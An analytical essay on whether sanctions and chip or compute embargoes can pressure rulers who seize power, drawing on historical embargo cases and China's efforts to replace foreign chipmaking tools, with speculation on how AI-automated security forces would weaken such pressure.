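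Studies disagree about whether sanctions help or harm democracy. Dursun Peksen and Cooper Drury found in 2010, using data from 1972 to 2000, that sanctions reduced democratic freedoms in the target country and that the broadest sanctions did the most harm. A government under sanctions has less money to keep people content and more reason to fear them, so it arrests more of them. The review chapter on political stability also reports substantial evidence that sanctions increase both repression and protest.

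Von Soest and Wahman reached a more favourable conclusion by separating sanctions by purpose. Between 1990 and 2010, sanctions as a whole did not generally raise the level of democracy in authoritarian states, but those explicitly aimed at democracy were associated with improvements. This may be partly because senders demand democracy where it already has a chance. The sanctions could plausibly also have an effect themselves, since a ruler can end them by holding an election, which would not end an embargo over, for example, nuclear weapons.

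A clear demand is not enough, though. ECOWAS told Niger's junta to return Bazoum to office, but that meant giving power back to a man the soldiers had locked up and who could then have put them on trial. Guatemala's officers had an easier way out. They could abandon Serrano and Espina, accept a civilian president and present themselves as the army that had saved the constitution.

### If machines replace the people whom sanctions frighten

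No study covers an automated state, so any conclusion about one is an inference from governments that relied on people. An officer's decision to rebel is a good place to start. Langer assumes that plotters go ahead only if

*pB* + (1 − *p*)*C* > *U*,

where *p* is the chance that the coup succeeds, *B* is what the plotters gain if it does, *C* is what happens to them if it fails, and *U* is the value of their life under the present ruler.

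Suppose *B* is 10, *C* is −10 and *U* is 2. An officer will then rebel only if the chance of success is above 0.6. If sanctions reduce the officer's pay and privileges until *U* is 0, the threshold falls to 0.5. An officer who puts the chance at 0.55 would stay loyal before the sanctions and rebel afterwards.

If the ruler then guards the palace with armed robots and the chance of success drops to 0.2, the left side becomes 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6. The officer will rebel only if life under the ruler is worse than −6, on a scale where a failed plotter's fate is −10. Sanctions on pay and bank accounts could hardly make it that bad, so the officer does nothing, even if they hate the ruler as much as before.

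Desertion similarly becomes a weaker check as machines replace people in the security forces. Suppose a ruler needs 30 of every 100 units to obey. If all 100 are human, the ruler falls when more than 70 per cent of them desert. If 20 are machines, the ruler needs only 10 of the 80 human units, so more than 87.5 per cent have to desert. With 30 reliable machine units, the ruler survives even if every human unit deserts.

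The table extends the reasoning to the other ways outside pressure has affected rulers. All entries in the second column are inferences.

| Effect on a government run by people | Likely change if AI systems do their work |
|---|---|
| Officers and officials lose income and desert | Weakens with each replacement, and stops mattering once the machines alone are enough |
| Business owners lose markets and turn against the ruler | Weakens if the ruler no longer needs their support or their workers; owners of power stations and data centres keep some influence |
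| Foreign support encourages judges and election officials to resist | They can still declare the ruler illegitimate, but the ruler can run the courts and the vote without them |
| Hardship brings people out to protest | Weakens, because automated surveillance and policing make repression cheaper |
| People rally behind the ruler against foreigners | Also matters less, so sanctions that anger the public do the ruler less good |
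| The government runs short of foreign money | Remains, though a smaller payroll leaves more for machines |
| Supplies for the ruler's own machinery stop | Becomes more important, because the ruler relies on more machinery |

Automation would also remove some of the reasons sanctions fail. In Niger, the junta gained from public anger at the sanctions. A ruler who doesn't need the public gains little from its anger, so foreign governments would have less reason to worry that sanctions will backfire politically. They would have just as much reason to worry about the hardship sanctions cause, which was the reason ECOWAS gave for ending its sanctions.

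The finding about personalist rulers would be the most misleading one to apply unchanged to a ruler with an automated army and civil service. Personalist rulers in the data are vulnerable to sanctions because they buy loyalty person by person and run out of money. A ruler with an automated army and civil service would hold more personal power than any of them but would have much less loyalty to buy, and so might withstand sanctions as well as the party regimes have.

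Some people would remain indispensable for a while. A few hundred engineers might keep a small state's data centres running, and losing a dozen of them could do more damage than losing a battalion. Foreign governments could freeze the engineers' bank accounts, or offer them asylum and a job. But a ruler can pay a few hundred people very well and watch them all closely, which Serrano could not do with an entire officer corps. AI systems may eventually take over the engineers' work too.

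A ruler who governs with computers could withstand an electricity cut like Niger's by choosing who loses power. A country that normally has 1,000 megawatts and loses 70 per cent of it has 300 left. If its surveillance system runs on 20,000 accelerators that use 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling (both figures are invented), they need 30 megawatts. The ruler could keep them running by leaving most homes and factories dark, provided the residents and factory owners had no way to retaliate. To threaten the system, suppliers would have to withhold something the ruler cannot take from the public, such as cloud services or specialised spare parts.

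The Guatemalan case and the statistics are weak evidence about an American ruler, because no foreign government has ever imposed broad sanctions on the United States over how Americans are governed. Serrano faced pressure from Guatemala's largest market and most important ally, and no country holds that position toward the United States. For China, there is one relevant episode. After the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the United States and Europe stopped selling arms to China and suspended loans, but the party leadership stayed in power and most of the economic measures were gone within a few years. This fits the finding that party regimes withstand sanctions well.

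States that rent most of their computing most closely resemble the countries in these studies. Many have exporters who need a foreign market and officers who care what foreign governments think of them. A supplier's threat would have the most influence there in the first days of a power grab, while the officers are still deciding whom to obey and the ruler does not yet have the machines to replace the officers.

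## Did past embargoes drive their targets to self-sufficiency?

Niger's junta waited out the sanctions against it. Other governments under embargo have tried to end their dependence on the suppliers by stockpiling, smuggling, building factories or conquering the places the goods came from. If targets usually respond this way, suppliers may be able to use their leverage over a ruler only once, and even a threat may prompt the ruler to start developing a substitute. Few targets since the 1930s have become self-sufficient, but several used these methods to hold out for a decade or more.

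### Blockade and conquest in the 1930s

In *The Economic Weapon* (2022), the historian Nicholas Mulder makes the best-known case that sanctions backfire. The Allies blockaded Germany and its partners in the First World War, and Mulder estimates that close to a million people died of hunger as a result. The victors then made blockade the main weapon of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. In a newsletter essay named after the book, Tooze stresses how devastating people thought blockade was before there were fleets of heavy bombers.

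Small countries gave way to economic pressure. Greek troops who invaded Bulgaria in 1925 withdrew within about a week of the League of Nations' demand. Tocqueville 21's *Economic Sanctions and the Backlash to Liberal Internationalism*, a book review, lists Yugoslavia, Greece and Franco's Spain as the cases where sanctions succeeded, all fairly weak states.

Italy, Germany and Japan were stronger, and Mulder argues that "blockade-phobia" pushed them towards autarky. The League imposed sanctions on Italy in November 1935 for invading Ethiopia, but left out oil. Mussolini proclaimed a policy of self-sufficiency the following March and completed the conquest in May. The League lifted the sanctions in July. Hitler launched a plan in 1936 to prepare the German economy for war within four years. Domestic industry could not supply everything these governments wanted, so they also looked for territory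 with grain, ore and oil. A CIA review of Mulder's book concludes that fear of sanctions unintentionally helped to bring on the Second World War.

The main objection is that these regimes wanted to expand anyway. Hitler wrote about taking land in Eastern Europe in the mid-1920s. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, four years before the League first imposed sanctions. Mulder can answer that the wartime blockade came before both, and that Japanese officers who had studied it wanted Manchuria partly for its resources. But a government can fear blockade because it already intends to start a war. The fear probably influenced when these countries attacked and which territory they targeted first more than whether they attacked. A ruler planning a power grab is in a similar position, since the plan is a reason to prepare for sanctions.

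German factories replaced a good deal of imported oil and natural rubber. German chemists could make petrol by treating coal with hydrogen under high pressure, and in December 1933 the government guaranteed the chemical company IG Farben a price for it several times that of imported fuel. By early 1944 synthetic plants made about half of Germany's oil products and more than nine-tenths of its aviation petrol. Output of synthetic rubber rose from about 22,000 tonnes in 1939 to nearly 120,000 in 1943, enough to replace most natural rubber.

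Germany had, however, replaced its dependence on foreign fuel with dependence on a few large domestic plants, which American bombers began attacking in May 1944. Production of synthetic aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tonnes in April to 5,000 in September.

Japan had no comparable substitute. It bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States, and its synthetic fuel programme fell far short of its targets. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, which soon cut off the oil. Britain and the Dutch East Indies followed. The Americans wanted Japan to leave China as well as Indochina. Japan had roughly two years' supply of oil in storage, and naval leaders argued that every month of waiting left less fuel to fight with. Japan attacked in December, and by March 1942 it held the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

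This embargo was well designed by the test in the first section, because the shortage would have arrived long before any substitute. But the test doesn't account for a target that attacks while it still has stockpiles. Conquest would work less well against a chip embargo, because a captured chip factory would still need Dutch engineers and Japanese chemicals, whereas an oilfield will produce for whoever captures and repairs it.

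### Rhodesia after 1965

On 11 November 1965 Ian Smith's government declared Rhodesia independent of Britain to keep the white minority in power. The sanctions that followed are one of the closest precedents for an embargo against a power grab. The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, expected them to work in "weeks rather than months".

That prediction was reasonable. According to Mlambo's *Prelude to the 1979 Lancaster House Constitutional Conference on Rhodesia* (2005), exports came to about 40 per cent of national income, tobacco made up about 30 per cent of exports, and Britain itself was among the biggest customers. Smith's government nevertheless lasted until 1979.

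Rhodesia had 13 months to prepare for sanctions, because Britain had threatened them in October 1964. Before declaring independence, it built up stocks of petrol and vehicles, moved more than half of its foreign reserves out of Britain's reach, and waited until farmers had sold the year's tobacco. Afterwards it stopped paying more than £160 million of debt that Britain had guaranteed.

South Africa and Portuguese-ruled Mozambique refused to join the embargo on Rhodesia. The Royal Navy patrolled off the port of Beira to stop oil, so tankers used other ports in Mozambique. Fuel from Shell and BP also reached the Rhodesian state's purchasing agency through independent dealers in South Africa. Rhodesian goods left the country labelled as South African or Mozambican. From 1972, American law permitted imports of Rhodesian chrome because the main alternative supplier was the Soviet Union.

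Rhodesia's exports fell by 39 per cent in 1966, and its tobacco crop shrank from 110 million kilograms to 60 million by the end of the decade. But the economy grew by an average of 9.5 per cent a year from 1966 to 1974, according to Bond (1993) in *The Rise and Fall of the Rhodesian Economy*. The number of different products it manufactured rose from 602 in 1963 to 3,837 in 1970. Hoogvelt and Child (1973) argued in *Rhodesia Economic Blockade* that the blockade had forced the country into successful import substitution (making at home what a country used to import), and that it had done so precisely because some trade still got through.

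Later research attributes less of Rhodesia's manufacturing growth to sanctions. Bond cites the economist Roger Riddell's finding that import substitution accounted for only 30 per cent of that growth between 1964 and 1978, while rising domestic demand accounted for 61 per cent. Manufacturers had been using less than 60 per cent of their capacity in 1962, so much of the boom came from using idle machines that Rhodesia had imported before the embargo.

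After about ten years, those machines were wearing out. Mlambo describes old plants with no spare parts and too little foreign currency to replace them. World oil prices had jumped, and Rhodesia also had to pay smugglers a markup. By 1978 the economy was more than 12 per cent smaller in real terms than in 1975. Meanwhile a guerrilla war was spreading, and the defence ministry's budget rose sevenfold in six years.

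South Africa then changed sides. It wanted a settlement and withheld supplies until Smith agreed to negotiate, a step Mlambo considers decisive. Mlambo concludes that sanctions were a significant cause of the 1979 settlement but not the most important one. That seems right, since without the war the shrinking economy might have lasted much longer. But the embargo made the war harder to pay for and left Smith with one supplier he could not do without.

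### South Africa's oil, arms and machines

South Africa had much longer to prepare for isolation. Arab states imposed an oil embargo on the country in 1973, and the United Nations Security Council added a binding arms embargo in 1977, according to a chronology by the Overseas Development Institute.

South Africa has plenty of coal, and it used a German process to turn coal into liquid fuel. Its first plant opened in 1955, and two much larger ones followed in 1980 and 1982. The CIA's *South Africa* (1985), a declassified assessment, estimated that the three plants met about 40 per cent of the country's needs. The African National Congress was fighting the apartheid government and had reason to belittle the plants, but its *Oil Fuels Apartheid* (1985) estimated that they could meet 37 per cent. It put their cost at more than $10 billion.

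South Africa had to import the rest by tanker. Iran was the main supplier until its revolution in 1979, and after that South Africa bought oil secretly from traders at a premium. In 1980 the government paid oil companies a subsidy of $8 for each imported barrel. It passed the cost of such payments on to motorists through a fuel levy, as Politicsweb's *BP in SA in the final decade of apartheid* describes.

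It also filled storage sites with crude oil. The CIA estimated the reserve at 230 million barrels in 1985. The plants could make 104,000 barrels a day, and if that was 40 per cent of consumption, imports were about 156,000. The reserve would then have replaced them for

230,000,000 / 156,000 ≈ 1,474 days,

or four years. The Mail & Guardian later put the peak at 150 million barrels, which would have lasted about two years and eight months. Either figure is far longer than most embargoes have held together.

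Machinery was a greater weakness. After 25 years of trying to become self-sufficient, South Africa still imported almost all its capital equipment, because its market was too small to support machine factories. The CIA thought the country could build such factories in three or four years, but that they would make fewer and worse machines at a much higher cost. The agency also expected computers to be hard to replace. But most of the vital electronic parts that South Africa did not make would fit in a suitcase, so an embargo on them would be hard to enforce.

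The arms embargo had a similar result. South Africa became a major manufacturer and exporter of weapons, according to South African History Online. It built good artillery and armoured vehicles, some from foreign designs, but never a new fighter of its own. Instead, it rebuilt old French Mirages with Israeli help, and by 1988 Cuban pilots over Angola were flying more modern Soviet planes.

By then South Africa's most urgent problem was debt. In June 1985 the CIA noted that two-thirds of the country's foreign commercial debt was short-term and that its reserves would pay for less than two months of imports, but the agency expected bans on new loans to have little immediate effect. Within weeks Chase Manhattan and other banks stopped renewing loans because of the unrest, and in September the government froze repayments. The CIA's *South Africa* (1986) conceded that worried business people could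 magnify quite small pressures. It also judged that two decades of preparation had protected the economy fairly well but had slowed growth considerably.

Historians disagree about how much this contributed to the end of apartheid. Philip Levy concludes in *Sanctions on South Africa* that the sanctions of the mid-1980s probably played a very small part, mainly a psychological one, because their economic impact was limited and the political change came years later. Nelson Mandela had "no doubt" that they had helped, according to WHYY's *Mandela's South Africa makes case for potency of economic sanctions*. Levy's argument about timing applies less well to the loan crisis, which did immediate damage. But South Africa also faced strikes and an uprising at home, and the government depended on black workers, who made up nearly 70 per cent of the labour force.

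### Japan's 2019 controls on South Korea

The closest precedent from the chip industry lasted less than four years. On 1 July 2019 Japan announced that, from 4 July, its companies would need an individual licence for each sale to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide (a tough film used in displays). Japan said South Korea had handled sensitive goods carelessly. Many people saw the rule as retaliation for South Korean court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers.

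Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, compared the restricted trade with similar trade that Japan had not restricted. They found that the controls cut Japan's exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea by 96.8 per cent but did not cause a large fall in exports of the other two chemicals. Japan kept granting licences for photoresist, the chemical that South Korea would have found hardest to replace.

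| Chemical | Japan's share of South Korea's imports, 2018 | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32% | Japan's share fell to 4% within months in 2019; Korean companies increased production |
| Photoresist | 88% | Still 65% in 2024 |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 21% | No large fall caused by the controls; the United States and China already sold more |

(The 2018 shares come from Makioka and Zhang, and the later ones from ETNews and SemiMedia. SemiMedia puts the photoresist share in 2018 at 93 per cent, probably because it counts a different set of products.)

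South Korea did replace some of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride. Imports from Japan fell from 19,835 tonnes in 2019 to 4,942 in 2020, according to customs figures in ETNews, a Korean newspaper. Imports from other countries fell too, which suggests that Korean companies were making more, not just buying elsewhere. But China supplied three-quarters of the remaining imports, so part of the dependence moved to China. Trade statistics also count ordinary and chip-grade hydrogen fluoride together, so they don't show how much of the purest kind Korean companies made.

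Some of the change was only rerouting. Makioka and Zhang found that South Korea bought more of the restricted chemicals from Belgium, the United States and Taiwan. Japan's JSR partly owns a plant in Belgium that makes EUV photoresist. Photoresist from that plant counts as a Belgian import even though a Japanese company still controls the recipe.

SemiMedia credits a national programme with helping companies such as Dongjin Semichem to develop photoresist in South Korea. By mid-2022, Nikkei was reporting that the programme had stalled and that imports from Japan were rising again, according to Asia Economy's *3 Years of Japan's Export Restrictions*. Japan still lost over a quarter of its share of the market, although it had never cut off supply. The licence requirement alone persuaded the South Korean government and its chipmakers to pay for alternatives. Japan's own suppliers bore much of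 the cost. Kwon's *Export Restrictions Backfire on Japanese Companies* cites an estimate that their hydrogen fluoride sales to South Korea in 2020 were about 90 per cent lower than before the controls.

Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, after a new South Korean president proposed to compensate the labourers from a Korean fund. Both governments also wanted to cooperate against North Korea, so the controls may have contributed little to the settlement.

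### Russia before and after 2022

Russia had eight years to prepare for the sanctions of 2022. After the first Western sanctions over Crimea in 2014, it moved much of its central bank's reserves from dollars into gold and Chinese yuan, and set up its own bank card and payment messaging systems. The cards kept shops running in 2022, when Visa and Mastercard left. Moving the reserves only partly worked, because Western governments still froze about $300 billion, nearly half the total.

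Russia's preparations were least successful in chips. Russian companies had designed their own processors, Elbrus and Baikal, but TSMC manufactured them and stopped when Taiwan joined the export controls. Russia's own factories could only make types of chips that the leading companies had introduced almost 20 years earlier.

Smuggling made up much of the difference. Traders in Hong Kong, mainland China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates bought Western chips and resold them to Russia. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of goods critical to its weapons in the first ten months of 2023 were only about a tenth below their pre-invasion level. But Russia had to pay more for them. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that between 2021 and 2024 the prices of export-controlled goods from China rose by 87 per cent for Russian buyers and 9 per cent for others.

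The embargo therefore largely made parts more expensive for Russia's arms factories rather than cutting off their supply. Missiles and drones use ordinary chips that manufacturers sell by the million through distributors, and nobody can track each one. Smugglers would find it harder to supply a large AI data centre. Russia has built none comparable to the American or Chinese ones, although it was also far behind before 2022. Its experience is therefore better evidence about whether a ruler could keep police drones flying than about whether one could stay at the frontier of AI.

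### Why the threat alone makes targets pay

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) presents a formal model of why countries spend money to escape leverage that nobody has yet used. In the model, a dominant country, the hegemon, controls an input such as a payment system. Other governments first decide how much to tax that input and subsidise a domestic alternative. The hegemon then makes demands of foreign firms and threatens to cut off any that refuse.

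Let *V* be what a firm earns with access to the input, *V*₀ what it earns if cut off, and *T* the value of the concessions the hegemon demands. The firm complies only if

*V* − *T* ≥ *V*₀.

A hegemon that extracts as much as it can will set *T* = *V* − *V*₀, which leaves the firm with *V*₀. The firm then gains nothing from the foreign input, however good it is. Its government can help it only by improving the alternative at home, which raises *V*₀.

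Suppose, with invented figures, that a country earns 100 a year with foreign chips and would earn 60 without them. The supplier can extract concessions worth 40, leaving the country with 60. If the country spent 10 a year on a chip industry that let it earn 80 without foreign chips, it would have 90 with foreign chips and 70 without, after that expense. The supplier could then extract only 20. The country would be 10 better off and the supplier 20 worse off, for a combined loss equal to the 10 spent on the chip industry.

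In the simplest version of the model, every country bans the hegemon's input completely, which leaves all of them poorer than if coercion had been impossible. Clayton and colleagues call this an extreme result. Their general model predicts only a tendency in that direction, which fits South Korea's experience better.

The hegemon can do better by limiting how much it can take. If the supplier in the example could credibly promise never to take more than 25, the country would keep 75 without building anything, and both would gain. Clayton and colleagues suggest this is one reason powerful countries accept international rules, and that the American and Chinese governments have recently become less committed to such rules.

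A promise of this kind could in principle cover power grabs. If chip suppliers could bind themselves to withhold chips only when someone seizes power illegally, an elected government would have little reason to pay for protection against a cutoff. A leader planning a self-coup would still want that protection but might struggle to justify the expense. Few governments would believe the promise now, because suppliers already use chips to bargain over tariffs and technology.

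The model also shows how much a small alternative can matter. Clayton and colleagues measure power from the share of a country's spending that goes to the hegemon's inputs and from how easily firms can switch. In the type of production function they use, losing inputs that make up a share *w* of spending multiplies a firm's costs by

(1 − *w*)^(−1/(*e* − 1)),

where *e* is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input replaces another. If *e* is 3, losing half the supply raises costs by a factor of 1.4, losing 85 per cent by 2.6 and losing 95 per cent by 4.5. A target that finds another source for just a tenth of its supply can therefore escape a large part of the threat. By this arithmetic South Korea became much less exposed when Japan's share of its photoresist fell from 88 per cent to 65, although it still bought most of it from Japan.

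### What separates restraint from autarky

| Target | Warning | Outside help | Would giving way end the pressure? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, 1925 | Days | None that mattered | Yes, if its troops withdrew | Gave way |
| Japan, 1941 | About two years of worsening trade relations | Almost none for oil | Only by leaving China | Conquered new sources |
| Rhodesia, 1965 | 13 months | South Africa and Mozambique | Yes, but through majority rule | Held out for 14 years |
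| South Africa, 1970s and 1980s | Over a decade | Oil traders; Iran until 1979; Israel for arms | Yes, through reform | Partial self-sufficiency, then reform |
| South Korea, 2019 | Three days | Other suppliers, including a part-Japanese plant | Unclear at first | Replaced some inputs and rerouted others |
| Russia, 2022 | Eight years | China and several trading hubs | Unclear | Smuggled at higher prices |

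A threat deters only a ruler who hears it in advance, and that ruler then has time to prepare. Rhodesia filled its warehouses in a year, while South Africa needed decades and billions of dollars to replace two-fifths of its fuel. Advance warning therefore weakens a threat least when the input would take longer to replace than any plausible warning period and the ruler cannot store it. Cloud computing and the mirrors for EUV machines come closer to meeting these conditions than magnets or installed accelerators do.

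The smaller the home economy, the more a domestic substitute costs per unit. A chip factory with fixed costs of $1 billion a year adds $100 to the cost of each chip if it sells ten million a year, but $10,000 if it sells 100,000. Rhodesia and South Africa could make shoes or petrol for a small market, but not the machines used to produce them. Most states that rent their computing likewise have markets too small to support making their own chips. The United States and China can spread the fixed costs over far larger markets, and China's chip programme is the biggest attempt so far to build a domestic substitute.

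Embargoed governments have often relied more on help from other countries than on home production, and that help gives the helpers leverage. Italy relied increasingly on German coal after the League's sanctions, and Russia now relies on Chinese suppliers. Ian Smith's government in Rhodesia survived as long as South Africa found it useful. A usurper cut off by Western suppliers would probably turn to China for chips and cloud services. The usurper would then have to keep the Chinese government content, but that government is unlikely to insist on a return to free elections.

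For an embargo to work, giving in has to end it, and the ruler has to be able to survive giving in. The American sanctions law of 1986 listed what South Africa had to do, including freeing Mandela and legalising opposition parties, and President George H. W. Bush lifted the sanctions in 1991 once he judged that it had met the conditions. White South Africans kept their property and their votes. Japan's leaders in 1941 would have had to give up four years of conquest to end the embargo against them, and they chose war. Suppliers who want to restore the old order might therefore have to offer a usurper safe exile as well as resuming chip supplies.

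## How far has China replaced foreign chipmaking tools?

South Africa never built its own machine factories because too few companies there would have bought the machines. China has many buyers. *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (TrendForce, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese chipmakers will spend about $44 billion on factory equipment in 2026 and $61 billion in 2028. China's government has also been funding work on Chinese lithography machines since 2002. China's progress is therefore the best current measure of how long a large, rich country targeted by a supply cutoff would take to replace foreign tools. Replacement has taken a few years for some tools and may take around twenty for others.

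### What each control withheld

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan imposed their controls in stages, and at every stage China could still get something useful.

| Date | Government | What it restricted | What China could still get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands, under American pressure | EUV machines | All DUV machines |
| 2020 | United States | TSMC's production for Huawei | TSMC's production for other Chinese companies, including fronts for Huawei |
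| October 2022 | United States | The most powerful AI chips; American tools for advanced factories | Slightly weaker chips; Dutch and Japanese tools; rented computing abroad |
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of chipmaking equipment | Less advanced equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | The newest DUV machines | Slightly older models that can still make advanced chips |
| October 2023 | United States | The weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the 2022 rule | A still weaker chip, the H20 |
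| September 2024 | Netherlands | Those older DUV models, unless the buyer had a licence | The same models, for buyers who got one |
| December 2024 | United States | High-bandwidth memory, more tools and many more companies | Tools for the memory maker CXMT, which stayed off the blacklist |

The October 2022 rule covered powerful chips that exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which closely resembled its best chip but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, as the primer *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls* describes. Blacklisted Chinese companies bought through shell companies, or built bridges between restricted factories and unrestricted ones.

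Lithography had an even larger gap. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a June 2026 study by a forecasting group. Some bans applied only to particular Chinese companies, and others in China bought the same machines aggressively, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a congressional report. (The CCP is China's ruling Communist Party.)

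*Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, concludes that chipmakers produced China's first 7-nanometre chips on foreign machines bought from ASML before the restrictions, not through a Chinese breakthrough in lithography.

### Etching, deposition and cleaning

Chinese toolmakers have gained most in the steps around lithography. Between 2019 and 2024 their market share rose by eight percentage points in both dry etching (etching with gases) and polishing, and from 2 to 7 per cent in deposition, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

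Those appear to be shares of the world market, and the change inside China is larger. Chinese tools made up about 35 per cent of the equipment in Chinese chip factories in 2025, up from 25 per cent in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*. A ten-point rise in one year is more plausible for new purchases than for all the machines in use, so the figures may mix the two measures. Analysts cited by TrendForce put the share at 20 to 30 per cent, still a steep rise from about 10 per cent three years earlier.

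The memory chipmaker YMTC bought roughly half its equipment from American companies until the United States restricted it in 2022. TrendForce reports that the company is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools. Its third factory in Wuhan has already passed the 50 per cent share of Chinese tools that the government reportedly requires, unofficially, for new capacity.

Foreign toolmakers are losing sales as a result. China's largest toolmaker, Naura, rose from eighth in the world in 2022 to fifth in 2025, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). Together, Japan's five largest toolmakers sold 10 per cent less to China in the year to March 2026, their first fall ever, according to TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026).

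Lithography lags far behind. Tom's Hardware puts Chinese companies' share of the domestic lithography market at about 18 per cent, but the figure probably includes many simple machines. SMEE, the oldest Chinese lithography company, has found most of its buyers in chip packaging, which needs much less precision than printing transistors. In Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*, an executive who supplies Chinese chipmakers said local lithography tools were "still a blank spot".

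### The first Chinese immersion machines

*China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* (The Information, July 2026) reported that a state-backed company had started making immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, founded in 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of state capital. The company has taken in teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a newer company with links to Huawei.

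Aishengna planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML expects to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026 and plans to raise its capacity by 30 per cent in 2027, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). That would bring ASML's output to 169 machines in 2027. At 20 machines a year, Aishengna would need nine years to make as many DUV machines as China imported between 2021 and 2024.

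Reports differ on how far along the first five machines are. A source told Reuters in late July that they still needed testing, and The Information expected deliveries during 2026. A day after the Reuters story, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered all five and that chip factories were trying them out. None of these reports says the machines are making chips for sale.

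Analysts at JP Morgan stressed that a few working machines are a long way from mass production, which requires speed, accuracy and reliability over thousands of wafers. Small errors also accumulate over repeated exposures. If a 7-nanometre chip needs 40 DUV exposures and each exposure ruins 1 per cent of the chips, 67 per cent survive (0.99⁴⁰). If a slightly less accurate machine ruins 3 per cent per exposure, only 30 per cent survive (0.97⁴⁰).

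A government might accept that rate even if it could bankrupt a company. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of the five machines could do 600,000 exposures a year. At 40 exposures a wafer, they would complete 75,000 wafers. If each wafer held 60 large processor chips and 30 per cent of them worked, that would be 1.35 million working chips a year. Nobody has shown that Aishengna's machines, which are designed for the much coarser 28-nanometre process, can print 7-nanometre chips. If they could, even five would matter a great deal to a ruler who wanted chips for the state and did not have to sell any.

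A Chinese machine may still need foreign parts and chemicals. SMEE claims that Chinese suppliers make more than 90 per cent of the key components in its machines for printing transistors (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). Aishengna's machines reportedly use some critical parts from Japan. Chinese companies supply less than 1 per cent of the photoresist for immersion machines (James, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, 2026). Japan could therefore stop even an entirely Chinese machine from working by withholding photoresist.

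### An EUV prototype and a weak light source

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secretive state project had completed an EUV prototype early that year. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and can generate EUV light, but by August 2026 it had produced no chips, according to James. Its builders used parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand through chains of intermediaries, the AI Futures Project notes. People on the project said it would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. Engineers can learn a lot from such a machine but can't mass-produce it from salvaged parts.

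In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source. It claims that 90 per cent of the components are Chinese, but mass production is three to five years away, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML's first high-volume machines needed about 250 watts, and its current ones use around 500.

So dim a source would make production very slow. Suppose a machine with a 500-watt source spends 16 seconds on each wafer, eight of them exposing it. With 15 watts the exposure would take

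8 × 500/15 ≈ 267 seconds,

and the machine would process about 13 wafers an hour instead of about 220.

The power of ASML's own light sources rose from roughly 10 watts in 2011 to 250 in 2017, so Langdao Silex's schedule is ambitious but not absurd. But a light source is only one part of a lithography machine, as *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* (Tom's Hardware) notes. Experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that the publicity is partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions are pointless. Such publicity could help the target of an embargo even if the machine never works, because suppliers who think a substitute is close have less reason to keep up costly restrictions.

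### How the forecasts have fared

The AI Futures Project based its June 2026 forecast on ASML's history, using two methods. The first starts with the year China began work on a technology and adds the years the world industry needed to bring it into commercial use. The second matches the best Chinese machine of 2025 to an old ASML machine and adds the years that passed before chipmakers reached the same milestone with ASML's later machines.

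| Milestone at commercial scale | Method | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV machines for 7-nanometre chips | Years the industry took | 2002 + 30 = 2032 | 2011 + 27 = 2038 |
| DUV machines for 7-nanometre chips | Matching ASML machine | 2025 + 8 = 2033 | 2025 + 11 = 2036 |
| EUV machines for 5-nanometre chips | Years the industry took | 2015 + 23 = 2038 | 2021 + 23 = 2044 |
| EUV machines for 5-nanometre chips | Matching ASML machine | 2025 + 12 = 2037 | 2025 + 14 = 2039 |

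These ranges understate the uncertainty because they account for doubt about which dates to use, but not for China moving faster or slower than ASML did. China could be faster because it knows which approaches failed, such as the xenon light source ASML tried before switching to tin. China's main state chip fund also has $48 billion to invest in its third phase. But Chinese suppliers have much less experience than Zeiss or TRUMPF, and Chinese chipmakers have less to teach a toolmaker than TSMC had.

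The reports of DUV production came out a month after the AI Futures Project's forecast and concern a different milestone, although ChinaTechNews presented them as an embarrassment for the forecasters. The project was predicting when Chinese machines would make 7-nanometre chips at commercial scale. It already assumed that Yuliangsheng had a 28-nanometre prototype in 2025 and was aiming for mass production in 2027. Five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 are close to that schedule, so they might justify bringing the DUV forecast forward by a year or so, but hardly by a decade.

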